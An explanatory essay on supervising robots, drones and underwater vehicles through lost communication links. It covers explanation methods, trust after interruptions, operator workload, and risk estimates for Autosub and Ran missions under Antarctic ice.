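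Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations instead in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They approximated a robot's behaviour with a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no rules, then used a language model to turn the rules behind the robot's current action into a sentence or two. The 29 participants watched a simulated rescue team, predicted a robot's next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

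With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with none, enough to raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 80%. Explanations by a human expert did about equally well. The odds with these explanations were also about 14 times as high as with text based on samples of the robot's past actions, and 18 times as high as with text that simply listed the rules. This suggests that those two kinds of text left people worse at predicting than no explanation at all.

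The cause may be that an explanation can sound right but describe the wrong strategy. In some situations, a robot moving east might be exploring rooms or going to clear rubble. When the robot was exploring, the language model GPT-4 assumed it was clearing rubble unless it had the decision rules. Without them, GPT-4 identified the robot's strategy in none of the 20 ambiguous cases. (GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do better.) Participants also could not reliably spot false details.

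Even a correct explanation of a vehicle's current action may not help an operator predict its later ones. When a robot was one step from finishing a task in the rubble-clearing condition, GPT-4 predicted its next move correctly only 40% of the time, because the rules behind the current action contained little information about the next one. An operator who has lost contact for several minutes mainly needs to know what the vehicle does after the action that was explained.

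In both experiments, people could also see the robot's situation when they made their predictions. A closer test of a lost link would remove that view. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which compares augmented-reality and mobile displays, describes a suitable method. The researchers interrupt a task three times and ask where the robot is, how it is moving and which room it will enter next. A lost-link trial could freeze the operator's screen, then pause after 30 seconds, two minutes and six minutes for her to mark where she thinks the aircraft is on a map.

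### Predictable motion and legible motion

Someone who can see the vehicle but does not know its plan has to infer its goal from its movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it, and as predictable if the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

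Suppose the survey drone may land in either of two neighbouring fields and heads for the eastern one. A straight path is predictable, but for the first half-minute a farmer below could not tell which field the drone was heading for. If it first swung wide to the east, the farmer would know sooner, but the operator, who expected a straight path, would be wrong about where it was.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, developed a method that exaggerates a robot's movement to reveal its goal but limits how far the movement may depart from what people expect. Observers could read the robot's intent more easily when the movement stayed within this limit, but became confused and less confident when it went further.

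Legible motion, which shows observers what a drone is about to do, may be very helpful to a farmer on the ground or a controller with a radar track, but it doesn't help an operator who cannot see the drone. Writing the revealing manoeuvre into the plan is one way to help all three. If the operator knows that the drone always swings wide before landing, she can include the swing in her prediction, and the farmer can still see that the drone is about to land.

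### Explaining what happened after contact returns

When the signal comes back, the operator has to work out what the vehicle did and why before she can safely give it new commands. In January 2012, Tech Briefs described an approach to this problem from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It began with a study of people working with a remote autonomous vehicle. Missing context made the returned data hard to interpret and led to errors in the vehicle's commands, which became more frequent as the vehicle took on more functions itself. The article does not name the study, but the description resembles the Chilean rover project that Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen followed for two years and described in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007).

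Terrance Huntsberger of JPL designed software to fill in the missing context. It compares what the vehicle did with a library of known behaviours, learns sequences that are not in the library, and produces rules that explain the vehicle's choice. The operator can ask for more or less detail, down to the sensor readings behind a decision. In one example, two boats approach each other head-on, and several competing behaviours feed a program that sets the rudder and throttle. If a boat turns to avoid a collision, an operator who sees only the new heading might think it has abandoned its route.

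How much explanation an operator needs depends on what surprised her. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 people rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation for unexpected robot actions, including the action itself, the goal behind it and the circumstances that led to it. For the survey drone, "landed in the stubble field" repeats what the map already shows. "Landed because the headwind raised the estimated risk of running out of battery to 8%" lets the operator check the wind reading and correct her idea of when the drone will land.

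The explanation should come from the vehicle's records, since people are poor at spotting false details in a plausible account. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations like theirs, which a separate program produces from observed behaviour, may not reflect how the robot made its decision. The explanation can also wait a few seconds, because the drone may still be flying home and the operator needs to know what it will do next before she reads why it turned.

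### Plans that need little communication

Designers can also make the operator's task easier by choosing plans that depend less on contact. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) did this for teams of robots in *Planning Not to Talk*. In their main example, two robots have to travel through mountains to separate targets without coming too close to each other. They can take turns using a short, safe lower valley, which requires constant communication, or one can use an upper valley and risk falling into the lake beside it.

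In this method, each robot simulates its teammate's position when contact fails, starting from the last position it received. At every step, it calculates what the whole team should do, makes its own move and simulates its teammate's. When contact returns, it replaces the simulated position with the real one. Like a predictive display, the simulation becomes less reliable over time. In the experiment, robots slipped off course on 5% of their moves, so the chance that a teammate had not slipped was about 60% after ten moves and 36% after 20.

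The other part is to choose a joint plan in which such errors matter less. The researchers measured how much the robots' paths depend on each other by their total correlation:

*C* = *H*(*X*₁) + *H*(*X*₂) − *H*(*X*₁, *X*₂)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two robots' paths. Suppose the robots toss one shared coin to decide which robot takes which valley. Each path has one bit of uncertainty, and the pair together also has one bit, so *C* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Without contact, each robot would have to toss its own coin, and half the time they would choose the same valley. If the first robot always takes the upper valley and the second always takes the lower one, *C* is zero, and the robots don't need to communicate.

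Karabag and colleagues proved that losing contact can lower the team's chance of success by at most √(1 − e^(−*C*)), with *C* in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). When *C* is zero, a loss of contact costs nothing. Their software looked for plans that balanced a high chance of success against path length and dependence. In simulation, it sent the robots through separate valleys:

| Plan | Success with full contact | Success with no contact |
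|---|---|---|
| Share the lower valley | 99% | 82% |
| Use separate valleys | 97% | 97% |

The independent plan succeeds two percentage points less often than the shared plan when the link works and 15 points more often when it does not. If each mission has either perfect contact or none, the independent plan is better once more than about 12% of missions have no contact. Its advantage is smaller when gaps in contact are brief. The shared plan's success rate began to fall significantly only when communication failed at more than 40% of steps.

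A person can use the first part only to a limited extent. The robots all have the same plan and can simulate it exactly, while an operator may remember an old setting or misjudge a trade-off, as Narayan's participants did. A predictive display can run the imaginary copy for her. Modelling the operator is harder for the vehicle, because while it is flying home she may be telephoning a controller, driving out to look for it or launching a second drone to find it.

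Keeping an accurate picture of a whole team is harder still. Suppose two drones can each take any of three routes but never the same one, and the northern route is the likeliest for each. A display of each drone's likeliest route would show both in the north, which never happens. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes this problem. In an experiment with 20 people, participants answered questions about the team better with summaries of how the robots coordinated than with side-by-side displays of each robot's likeliest tasks.

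The second part of the method is easier for people to use because it replaces prediction with a simple agreement. The survey crew could decide that after a lost link the drone will use only the northern half of the farm and land in its far corner, while everyone on the ground stays in the southern half. This keeps the crew and the drone apart without either having to track the other. However, the drone may have to take a longer route, and the crew must wait before collecting it. The agreement also protects only the people who know about it, so a helicopter pilot crossing the farm would still need a warning.

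## How do interruptions affect trust and the decision to intervene?

An operator who has a good idea of what a vehicle that has lost communication is doing must still decide whether to leave it alone or try to recall it. Her choice depends largely on how much she trusts the vehicle, and an interruption can change that trust without giving her any evidence about the vehicle itself.

### Trust that matches the vehicle

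*The more you know* (2019), a paper on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's capabilities and performance. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways people can fall short of this. Misuse is relying on automation when its assumptions don't hold, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an operator may let a drone keep flying but check it every minute.

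When a drone loses contact, people may fail to intervene, like the supervisor at Nogales, because earlier aircraft came home by themselves. An operator alarmed by the silence may instead recall a drone that was working perfectly.

Suppose the survey drone's downlink fails but its uplink still works, so it keeps surveying and would obey a recall. Recalling a healthy drone costs £200 in lost work, while recalling a faulty one avoids an average loss of £4,000. The operator should therefore recall the drone if the chance of a fault is above 200/(200 + 4,000), or about 5%.

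Suppose that one flight in 100 develops a fault that cuts the downlink. At a hilly farm, where ridges also cut it on half of all healthy flights, a silent drone is faulty only about 2% of the time, so the operator should leave it alone. At a flat farm, where only 2% of healthy flights go silent, a silent drone is faulty about 34% of the time, so she should call it back. An operator who learned her habits at the hilly farm would rely on the drone too much at the flat one. Even if she correctly recalled silent drones at the flat farm, about two out of three would turn out to be healthy, and she could wrongly conclude that she should have left them alone.

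### Three minutes without an answer

In December 2023, researchers in Bristol tested how an interruption affects people who have just started working with their robots (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*). The 22 participants were 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each searched about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two small rovers, one flying a red flag and the other a blue one. Participants thought the rovers were autonomous, but staff were driving them.

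Participants used a tablet to scan codes on the walls. Five codes were one-point tasks they could do alone. The other five were five-point tasks, for which the participant had to call a rover and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. When nobody called them, the rovers followed a route around the edge of the room.

Communication worked throughout for half of the participants and failed from the third minute to the sixth for the other half. During the failure, the tablet first showed a warning of a possible communications problem, then responded to every call with a message that the robot was unavailable. The rovers kept to their route. The tablet then showed that communication was back, and the rovers responded to calls again.

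| Average per participant | Full communication | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages to the blue rover** | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| **Messages to the red rover** | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| **Scans done alone** | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| **Shared tasks, both rovers together** | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| **Time taken** | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |
| **Trust rating afterwards** | 81.1% | 60.5% |

The interrupted group sent almost three times as many messages, partly because their sessions lasted longer and partly because they sent more per minute (about 4.2, compared with 2.0 in the other group). They also did more scans alone. The room had only five solo codes, so both groups' averages must include some repeats or shared codes. The number of shared tasks did not differ significantly, because most people went back to them once the rovers responded.

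The effect of interruptions on trust is less clear than the final ratings suggest. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, analyse the same sessions, so the two papers count as one experiment. They found that average trust in the interrupted group fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The test treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which usually makes a change within a person harder to detect. The two groups' final ratings did differ significantly, partly because trust rose in the group with full communication.

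Webb and her co-authors also tracked how people moved. Among ten participants in the interrupted group, those whose walking pace matched the blue rover's less closely after the outage tended to report a larger loss of trust (a correlation of −0.65, p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result among the four such correlations they tested, two for each group. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19%. The researchers note that people may have found it hard to match the rover's pace again.

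### What the silence seemed to mean

In interviews, participants explained the same outage very differently. Some thought the rovers were busy with something more important, while others called them rude or selfish. Ratings of the rovers' integrity and teamwork also worsened in the interrupted group compared with the other group.

The most common first reaction was to call the other rover. This is a sensible test because if neither answers, the fault is probably in something they share, such as the tablet or the network. One participant first suspected a signal problem but started to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Calls made during the same outage all fail for the same reason, so repeated failures are little evidence about a robot's integrity.

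The wording on the tablet may have encouraged this interpretation. In a real loss of contact, the robot cannot send a message that it is unavailable, and the control station can report only that it has received nothing. The experiment therefore tested a mixture of silence and apparent refusal.

Some of the lost trust was reasonable, because the rovers were out of contact for three minutes of an eight-and-a-half-minute session, about 35% of the time. One participant regained only "half trust" after learning that a robot could cut out for a long time. That may be the right level of trust in the whole system, even though the rovers themselves never failed. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have lost trust in the communication channel rather than in the rovers.

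The sessions were also too short to show how trust recovers. After communication returned, participants in the interrupted group had, on average, only about two and a half minutes left. An operator who works with the same drone for months would see many outages and could learn what usually causes them.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

The same research group has since studied a related problem, but not by repeating the interruption. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a simulated robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 as they went along:

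| Average trust rating | Just before the refusal | At the refusal | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| **Explanation** | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial fall in trust, but trust recovered much better afterwards. The robot could explain itself immediately because the link was working. A vehicle that has lost its link can't explain itself until contact returns, and the game did not test whether a late explanation works as well.

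Two other studies are consistent with the idea that communication problems and errors reduce trust, though neither involved a lost link. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026; 29 participants), a robot that adapted its responses to the person lost its advantage on one measure of trust when it often failed to recognise speech. A second measure was less affected. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that, in construction-style tasks, people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors.

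Webb and Hunt's book chapter *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) still relies on the 22-person experiment for evidence on interruptions. Webb and Hunt propose that future experiments measure reliance directly by asking participants to choose between giving the robot a task and doing it themselves. A person can give a robot a low rating and still use it because there is no alternative, as many of the Bristol participants did when they went back to the shared tasks.

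### When two operators see different things

A link can also weaken trust without failing completely, by delivering old information. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, varied how often the screen updated while people directed simulated robots to push objects to a goal. Twenty students first worked alone, with updates ranging from continuous to one every 2.5 seconds. As the gaps between updates grew, the students worked more slowly and reported more effort and frustration. They gave about as many commands, but waited longer between them. Two stopped a session early at the longest gaps, and others reported headaches or tired eyes.

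The same students then worked in ten pairs, with nine robots per pair. Each person received updates every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds, and every pair tried all four combinations. Pairs finished fastest when both people had fast updates and slowest when both had slow ones. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

The mixed pairs are the most informative because both people were directing the same robots at the same time, so the differences between them came from the updates. The person with slow updates rated the system as less predictable and reliable, reported more effort, and had a poorer idea of what the robots were doing. In the study's terms, this person had gone "out of the loop" and no longer followed events closely enough to take a full part.

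If one person in a pair has to decide whether to stop a robot, the one with more recent information is usually better placed to do it. But not every student wanted one partner to get faster updates than the other. Ten preferred fast updates for themselves, even at their partner's expense, while five were willing to take the slow ones. Four preferred equal conditions, even if both partners got slow updates, and one liked slow updates because they gave more time to think.

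The experiment provides little evidence about longer outages, since even the slow group saw a new picture every 2.25 seconds. The link between the two people also worked perfectly. If two operators lost contact with each other as well, both might try to rescue the same robot, or each might assume that the other was doing it.

### How long can a robot go without attention?

The safest decision may be to leave a vehicle alone, but only for as long as it can manage. Its neglect tolerance is the time it performs acceptably without attention. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, call the expected value of this time "neglect time". They pair it with interaction time, the average time an operator needs to restore or maintain a vehicle's performance. Together these give a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control:

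fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it. One operator can serve 60/20 + 1 = 4 robots, because attending to the other three takes exactly the 60 seconds that the first can wait. This leaves no slack, so if she also needs five seconds to choose and switch to each robot, she can manage only three.

A lost link is a period of forced neglect. Suppose the operator has just finished with robot A when she loses contact with all four for 90 seconds. The robots have no contingency plan that would help, and she serves them in the usual order when contact returns:

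| Robot | Wait so far when contact fails | Wait when contact returns | Wait when she reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 60 s | 150 s | 150 s |
| **C** | 40 s | 130 s | 150 s |
| **D** | 20 s | 110 s | 150 s |
| **A** | 0 s | 90 s | 150 s |

Every robot waits two and a half times as long as it can tolerate. If each still needs only 20 seconds of attention, the operator is back on schedule after one round. But a robot that has gone too long without help may be stuck or lost. If each robot now takes 30 seconds to fix, a round of four takes 120 seconds and each waits 90 seconds between visits. That wait is also longer than it can tolerate, so it needs 30 seconds again at the next visit, and the operator never catches up. She can break the cycle by parking one robot, because a round of three takes 90 seconds and each robot then waits only 60.

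A smaller team would not have prevented the original problem, because even a single robot cannot tolerate 90 seconds alone. To get all four robots through the dropout, designers would need to raise the tolerance to 150 seconds, which is the normal 60-second wait plus the 90-second outage.

Two robots with the same average neglect time can also fare differently in a dropout. Suppose one always lasts 60 seconds without attention, while the other lasts 10 seconds half the time and 110 seconds the other half. The first never gets into trouble in a 30-second dropout and always does in a 90-second one, while the second gets into trouble half the time in either. Crandall and colleagues therefore model how likely a vehicle is to be in each possible state as the time since it last received attention grows. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that estimates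 fan-out more accurately than the usual models based on neglect time.

While the link works, a busy operator can see which robot is stuck and help it first, but when the link is lost she cannot tell which robot needs her most.

The operator's trust in the robots includes a belief about their neglect tolerance, which is how long they can work without her attention. If she thinks they can manage for only 30 seconds, the formula limits her to two robots, and half the robots she could run sit idle. If she thinks they can manage for 120 seconds, she may take on seven, and each will regularly wait twice as long as it should. She can correct either belief by watching what the robots do when nobody helps them, but she can't see this when the link is lost.

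### Search missions with and without a supervisor

In an Australian experiment, operators could watch robots work but were not allowed to direct them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes 16 missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US contest in which robot teams search tunnels and caves for objects. Four were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The controlled comparison comes from the other 12, which took place over three days at an outdoor site in Brisbane.

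In each run, three or four tracked and four-legged robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. The two operators were experts, each with about 100 earlier runs. On each day's course, an operator first supervised a run and could steer or redirect the robots at any time. The same operator then watched a run in which the robots chose their own routes. In this second run, only the robots' movement was unsupervised. The operator still checked their detections before submitting them, because the software raised many false alarms.

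The researchers report that supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects and autonomous teams found 81. Their mission logs show where the difference came from:

| Course and operator | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
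| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The autonomous column adds up to 79. The reported total of 81 appears to include two objects that the operator submitted after time ran out on course 2. Within the time limit, the difference was 11 objects, seven of which came from one pair of runs in which the autonomous robots did not get past a narrow gap. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 72.

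Supervision helped most when the robots got stuck and made little difference on an easy course. Supervised teams also covered about 11% more ground. Safety staff following the robots recorded two incidents in the supervised runs and three in the autonomous ones, too few to show that either was safer.

Directing the robots took up attention that the operators needed for other work. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when supervising, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots ran autonomously and they could only watch. They also rated supervision as more demanding. But the autonomous run always came second on the same course, so practice may explain some of the faster checking.

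### Why the operators stepped in

The operators steered robots directly for only about two minutes per supervised mission on average. More often, they suggested an area to search and let the robots find their own way. In interviews, they said they intervened to save time, to reach promising areas sooner, or to get robots through narrow gaps and rough ground. One operator sent a robot towards a branch of the course that the team had missed until late in the run.

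Operators also gave reasons for intervening that had less to do with the robots. One said he might have intervened more because equipment trouble had put him in a bad mood. Another mentioned "panic" as time ran out with areas still unsearched. On an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the autonomy had taken control and caused robots to roll over, damaging them. Taking over to prevent an accident can therefore still be disuse of the autonomy.

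Watching the robots work alone made both operators more confident in them. One had thought the route the robots chose would leave them too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it quickly. After about 100 runs each, these experts were still correcting their ideas of what the robots could do.

The two operators also wanted better information for deciding when to intervene. One couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he came to it and saw that it had not moved, so he asked for alerts. The other wanted more detailed terrain data and warnings about places where a robot might fall. The researchers concluded that robots should also communicate their plans and current difficulties, since operators may have intervened unnecessarily.

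These requests depend on a working radio link, which the researchers had provided by placing relays around the course beforehand. If a robot loses contact in a narrow gap, the operator receives no alert and cannot steer it through, so she has to decide before sending it whether it can get through alone.

One operator suggested that newcomers should first watch autonomous runs. They could learn how long the robots manage without help, but what they learned would depend on the course. A trainee who saw the robots find all 16 objects on course 3 would probably trust them too much on course 2, where one autonomous team found only seven.

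## How is risk judged when a vehicle will be out of contact for most of its mission?

Robotic submarines that explore under Antarctic ice spend most of each mission out of contact. Their operators expect this, so silence doesn't trigger a contingency plan. A vehicle that fails under the ice usually stays there, so before each launch its owner has to decide what chance of losing it is acceptable.

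### What gets through water and ice

Seawater absorbs satellite and Wi-Fi signals within centimetres because it conducts electricity. A submarine in open water can surface to fix its position and send data, but it can't surface under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, which can be hundreds of metres thick. There it has to work out its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with distance.

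Sound travels much further than radio in water but carries little information. In February 2005, according to Nicholls's *JR097 Cruise Report*, a ship's crew close to the British submarine Autosub2 could read its depth, speed and battery voltage and send it a command to start. They could track it out to three kilometres. Beyond that, they had only its beacon, which chirped every ten minutes normally and every minute in an emergency. They once heard the beacon from 26 kilometres away.

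The crew could locate the vehicle by timing the chirps from several places. This depended on the beacon's clock, which at one point had drifted by 1.72 seconds, long enough for sound to travel about 2.5 kilometres. The crew could also tell from the chirps that there was an emergency, but not what had caused it.

### The loss of Autosub2

Autosub2's first test near the Fimbul ice shelf went wrong because the team had loaded the wrong mission script. The vehicle dived and headed north until a timeout ended the mission. It surfaced after an hour, which it could not have done under the ice.

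On 13 February it travelled 25 kilometres under the shelf and came back. Its position estimate was off by 400 metres, or 0.8% of the distance travelled, when the team had expected 0.2%. They had allowed for such errors by placing the recovery point well clear of the ice.

Three days later they sent the vehicle in again. They tracked it until it was two kilometres under the ice, and then the ship left to do other work. Six hours after the start, the crew listened for the vehicle and heard its beacon chirping every minute from a fixed position, 17.5 kilometres from the starting point. Earlier missions had been fast enough to cover that distance in three to four hours, so the vehicle had probably been stuck for at least two. It had still not moved five days later.

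Autosub2's contingency plan for a serious fault was to abort the mission and float up. In open water, this brings a vehicle to the surface for collection, but under the ice shelf it probably left Autosub2 pressed against the underside of ice that Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) report was 250 metres thick.

In *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, Strutt (2006) reports that the board of inquiry blamed a technical failure but could not identify it without the vehicle. The board considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. Either could have switched the beacon to one chirp a minute, so the signal did not show which had occurred.

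The board thought the underlying fault most likely came from manufacture or assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%), design (14%), operations (7%) and external factors (1%). These percentages are the judgements of a panel that had to agree on each one, not counts of past accidents. The board criticised the development team for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk.

### Predicting the path and predicting the return

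The crew had predicted Autosub2's path well. It stopped only 194 metres to the side of its planned track, but it never came back. A predicted path helps people search for a missing vehicle, but to decide whether to launch one, it helps to know how often vehicles fail to return. Someone with records of many missions might know that this happens to one vehicle in ten without knowing where any of the missing vehicles are.

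The return rate is a matter of reliability rather than predictability, and engineers estimate it with survival analysis. This branch of statistics deals with how long something lasts, whether in hours or kilometres. The simplest model assumes that every kilometre is equally dangerous. If a vehicle can expect one loss per 500 kilometres, its chance of surviving *d* kilometres is

*S*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/500)

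A 60-kilometre mission therefore succeeds with probability e^(−0.12), or about 89%. The chance of surviving six such missions is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.

To estimate survival from real records, analysts also have to use the missions that ended safely. A vehicle that returns after 40 kilometres could have gone at least that far, but nobody knows how much further. Statisticians call such a record censored. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each mission only for the distance it covered. At each loss, it multiplies the survival estimate by the share of missions still running that survived. For five invented missions, this gives:

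| Distance | Outcome | Missions still running | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Returned | 5 | 100% |
| 20 km | Lost | 4 | 75% |
| 40 km | Returned | 3 | 75% |
| 50 km | Lost | 2 | 37.5% |
| 60 km | Returned | 1 | 37.5% |

Three of the five vehicles returned, but two of those three travelled less than 60 kilometres, so 60% would be too high an estimate of the chance that a vehicle returns from a 60-kilometre mission.

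### From faults to a survival curve

The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which ran Autosub2, could not use this method directly for its successor, Autosub3, because it had never lost an Autosub3, but it did have a long list of recorded faults. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes how the centre combined such records with expert judgement. An earlier paper gives many of the figures.

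*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports 67 faults in 2,184 kilometres, or one every 33 kilometres. Autosub2 had one about every 42 kilometres. Autosub3 was not necessarily worse, because the team had tested it hard to find its weaknesses. The count also doesn't show which faults would have been fatal under ice, since all these missions took place in open water.

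The researchers therefore asked outside specialists to judge 63 of the faults. For each one, the experts estimated the chance of losing the vehicle if the fault arose in open water, near the coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Eight experts' judgements went into the main model. The averages for five of them show how much they disagreed:

| Expert | Open water | Ice shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Rob McEwen | 0.3% | 39% |
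| Dana Yoerger | 7.2% | 37% |
| Tom Curtin | 2.2% | 20% |
| Barbara Fletcher | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Clayton Jones | 0.3% | 7.1% |

McEwen and Jones gave almost the same average for open water, but under an ice shelf McEwen's was more than five times as high as Jones's. The experts had to imagine what would happen after each fault, such as whether a damaged vehicle could still get out, and their experience differed. Brito and Griffiths also mention mental shortcuts such as anchoring, or staying too close to an initial number.

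Because both high and low estimates could be defensible, the researchers built an optimistic model and a pessimistic one, each averaging the estimates of the experts in that group. They grouped the experts by the spread of their answers, not by their averages. For missions under ice shelves, Curtin counted as an optimist and Fletcher as a pessimist, although Curtin's average was nearly three times Fletcher's.

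The two groups did not disagree in the same direction about every fault:

| Fault | Chance of loss under an ice shelf: optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| A loose line jammed the propulsion motor | 98% | 83% |
| A flooded actuator left a stern plane stuck | 89% | At most 73% |
| The vehicle headed off out of control | 65% | 78% |
| A network failure made the vehicle abort and surface | At most 41% | 84% |

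The network failure resembles one of the two leading explanations for the loss of Autosub2, and it divided the groups most.

Brito and Griffiths drew a survival curve by counting each fault as a fraction of a loss. Suppose the vehicle in the invented example had a fault at 20 kilometres with a 40% chance of causing a loss, rather than being lost there. With four missions still running, the survival estimate would fall to 1 − 0.4/4, or 90%, instead of 75%. In the optimistic model for ice shelves, survival fell by about ten percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and by two over the next 70.

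### What test runs change

Autosub3's risk was concentrated at the start, so the team could have it cover the first stretch, called the monitoring distance, where the ship could still recover it. On the optimistic curve, a vehicle that has survived 30 kilometres has a 98% chance (0.88/0.90) of surviving another 70. Without that first stretch, its chance of surviving 70 kilometres would be close to 88%. If the risk per kilometre were constant and known, a test run would not change the forecast, and a vehicle that had just completed 30 kilometres would still have an 89% chance of surviving the next 60.

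Test runs also provide evidence when the risk is constant but unknown. Suppose a new vehicle is equally likely to be good, with one loss per 500 kilometres, or bad, with one per 100. Its chance of surviving a 60-kilometre mission is then about 72%. After 100 kilometres of successful tests, the vehicle is more likely to be good, and the estimate rises to 78%. After 300 kilometres, it is 86%.

Neither benefit extends to dangers that exist only under the ice, such as hitting the underside of a glacier, however many open-water tests the vehicle completes.

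### The risk the owner accepted

In 2009 the team planned to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The minimum plan was three 60-kilometre missions in open water and three under the ice shelf. The full plan added three 120-kilometre missions under the shelf. The centre's director, as the "responsible owner", set an acceptable chance of losing the vehicle for each plan. The process bases this figure on the vehicle's price and the costs of operating and replacing it.

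| Plan | Loss risk accepted | First estimate, optimistic to pessimistic | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The first estimates were far too high, so the team redesigned a faulty actuator and added the monitoring distances. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports that the estimates were then exactly 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%. These estimates match the director's limits because the team chose monitoring distances that would meet them.

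The revised estimates depend on generous assumptions, including that Autosub3 would complete ten five-kilometre runs without a fault. In its June 2008 trials, it had four faults in four missions, and the centre's own experts estimated that one of these faults had a 67% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

The team also excluded all the faults recorded on the mission when the actuator failed, including a network failure that was only "possibly" a side effect. This treats the repair as certain to have worked. Brito and Dawson (2020) later pointed out that researchers had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will remove a danger.

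The first three missions under the glacier went as planned. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in but still returned to open water. Three of the centre's experts judged that such an incident had a 58% chance of ending in the loss of the vehicle. The same mission had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high, and the lead scientist wanted two more missions to study it, each with about 100 kilometres under the ice.

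The team added the collision to its model and fitted a Weibull curve, the family that Dean and colleagues used for controllers' reaction times:

*S*(*d*) = e^(−(*d*/3055)^0.5716)

Because the exponent 0.5716 is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further. With a monitoring distance of 48 kilometres, the team estimated a 5% risk for each mission and 9% for the two together. The director approved both missions, and the vehicle returned from each.

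However, the formula gives 5% only if the 48 kilometres in open water count towards the 100. If the vehicle travels another 100 kilometres under ice after those 48, the risk is about 8% per mission and 15% for the two missions together. The missions were 157 and 167 kilometres long, so the higher figures seem closer to the risk the director accepted.

Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the ice during the campaign. Brito and Griffiths attribute its survival to good reliability, but a less reliable vehicle could also have survived. If vehicles were lost on average once every 500 kilometres, the chance of completing 510 kilometres safely would be 36%. Even at one loss every 170 kilometres, it would be about 5%.

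### The loss of Ran

The University of Gothenburg's seven-metre submarine Ran had a longer record of success. In 2022 it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres over 27 days beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. On another expedition in early 2024, it failed to appear at its programmed meeting point after the last planned dive.

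The vehicle was working for a research programme, the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, which thinks it is probably still under Dotson. The programme dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) dates the university's announcement to 31 January, so the loss must have happened earlier.

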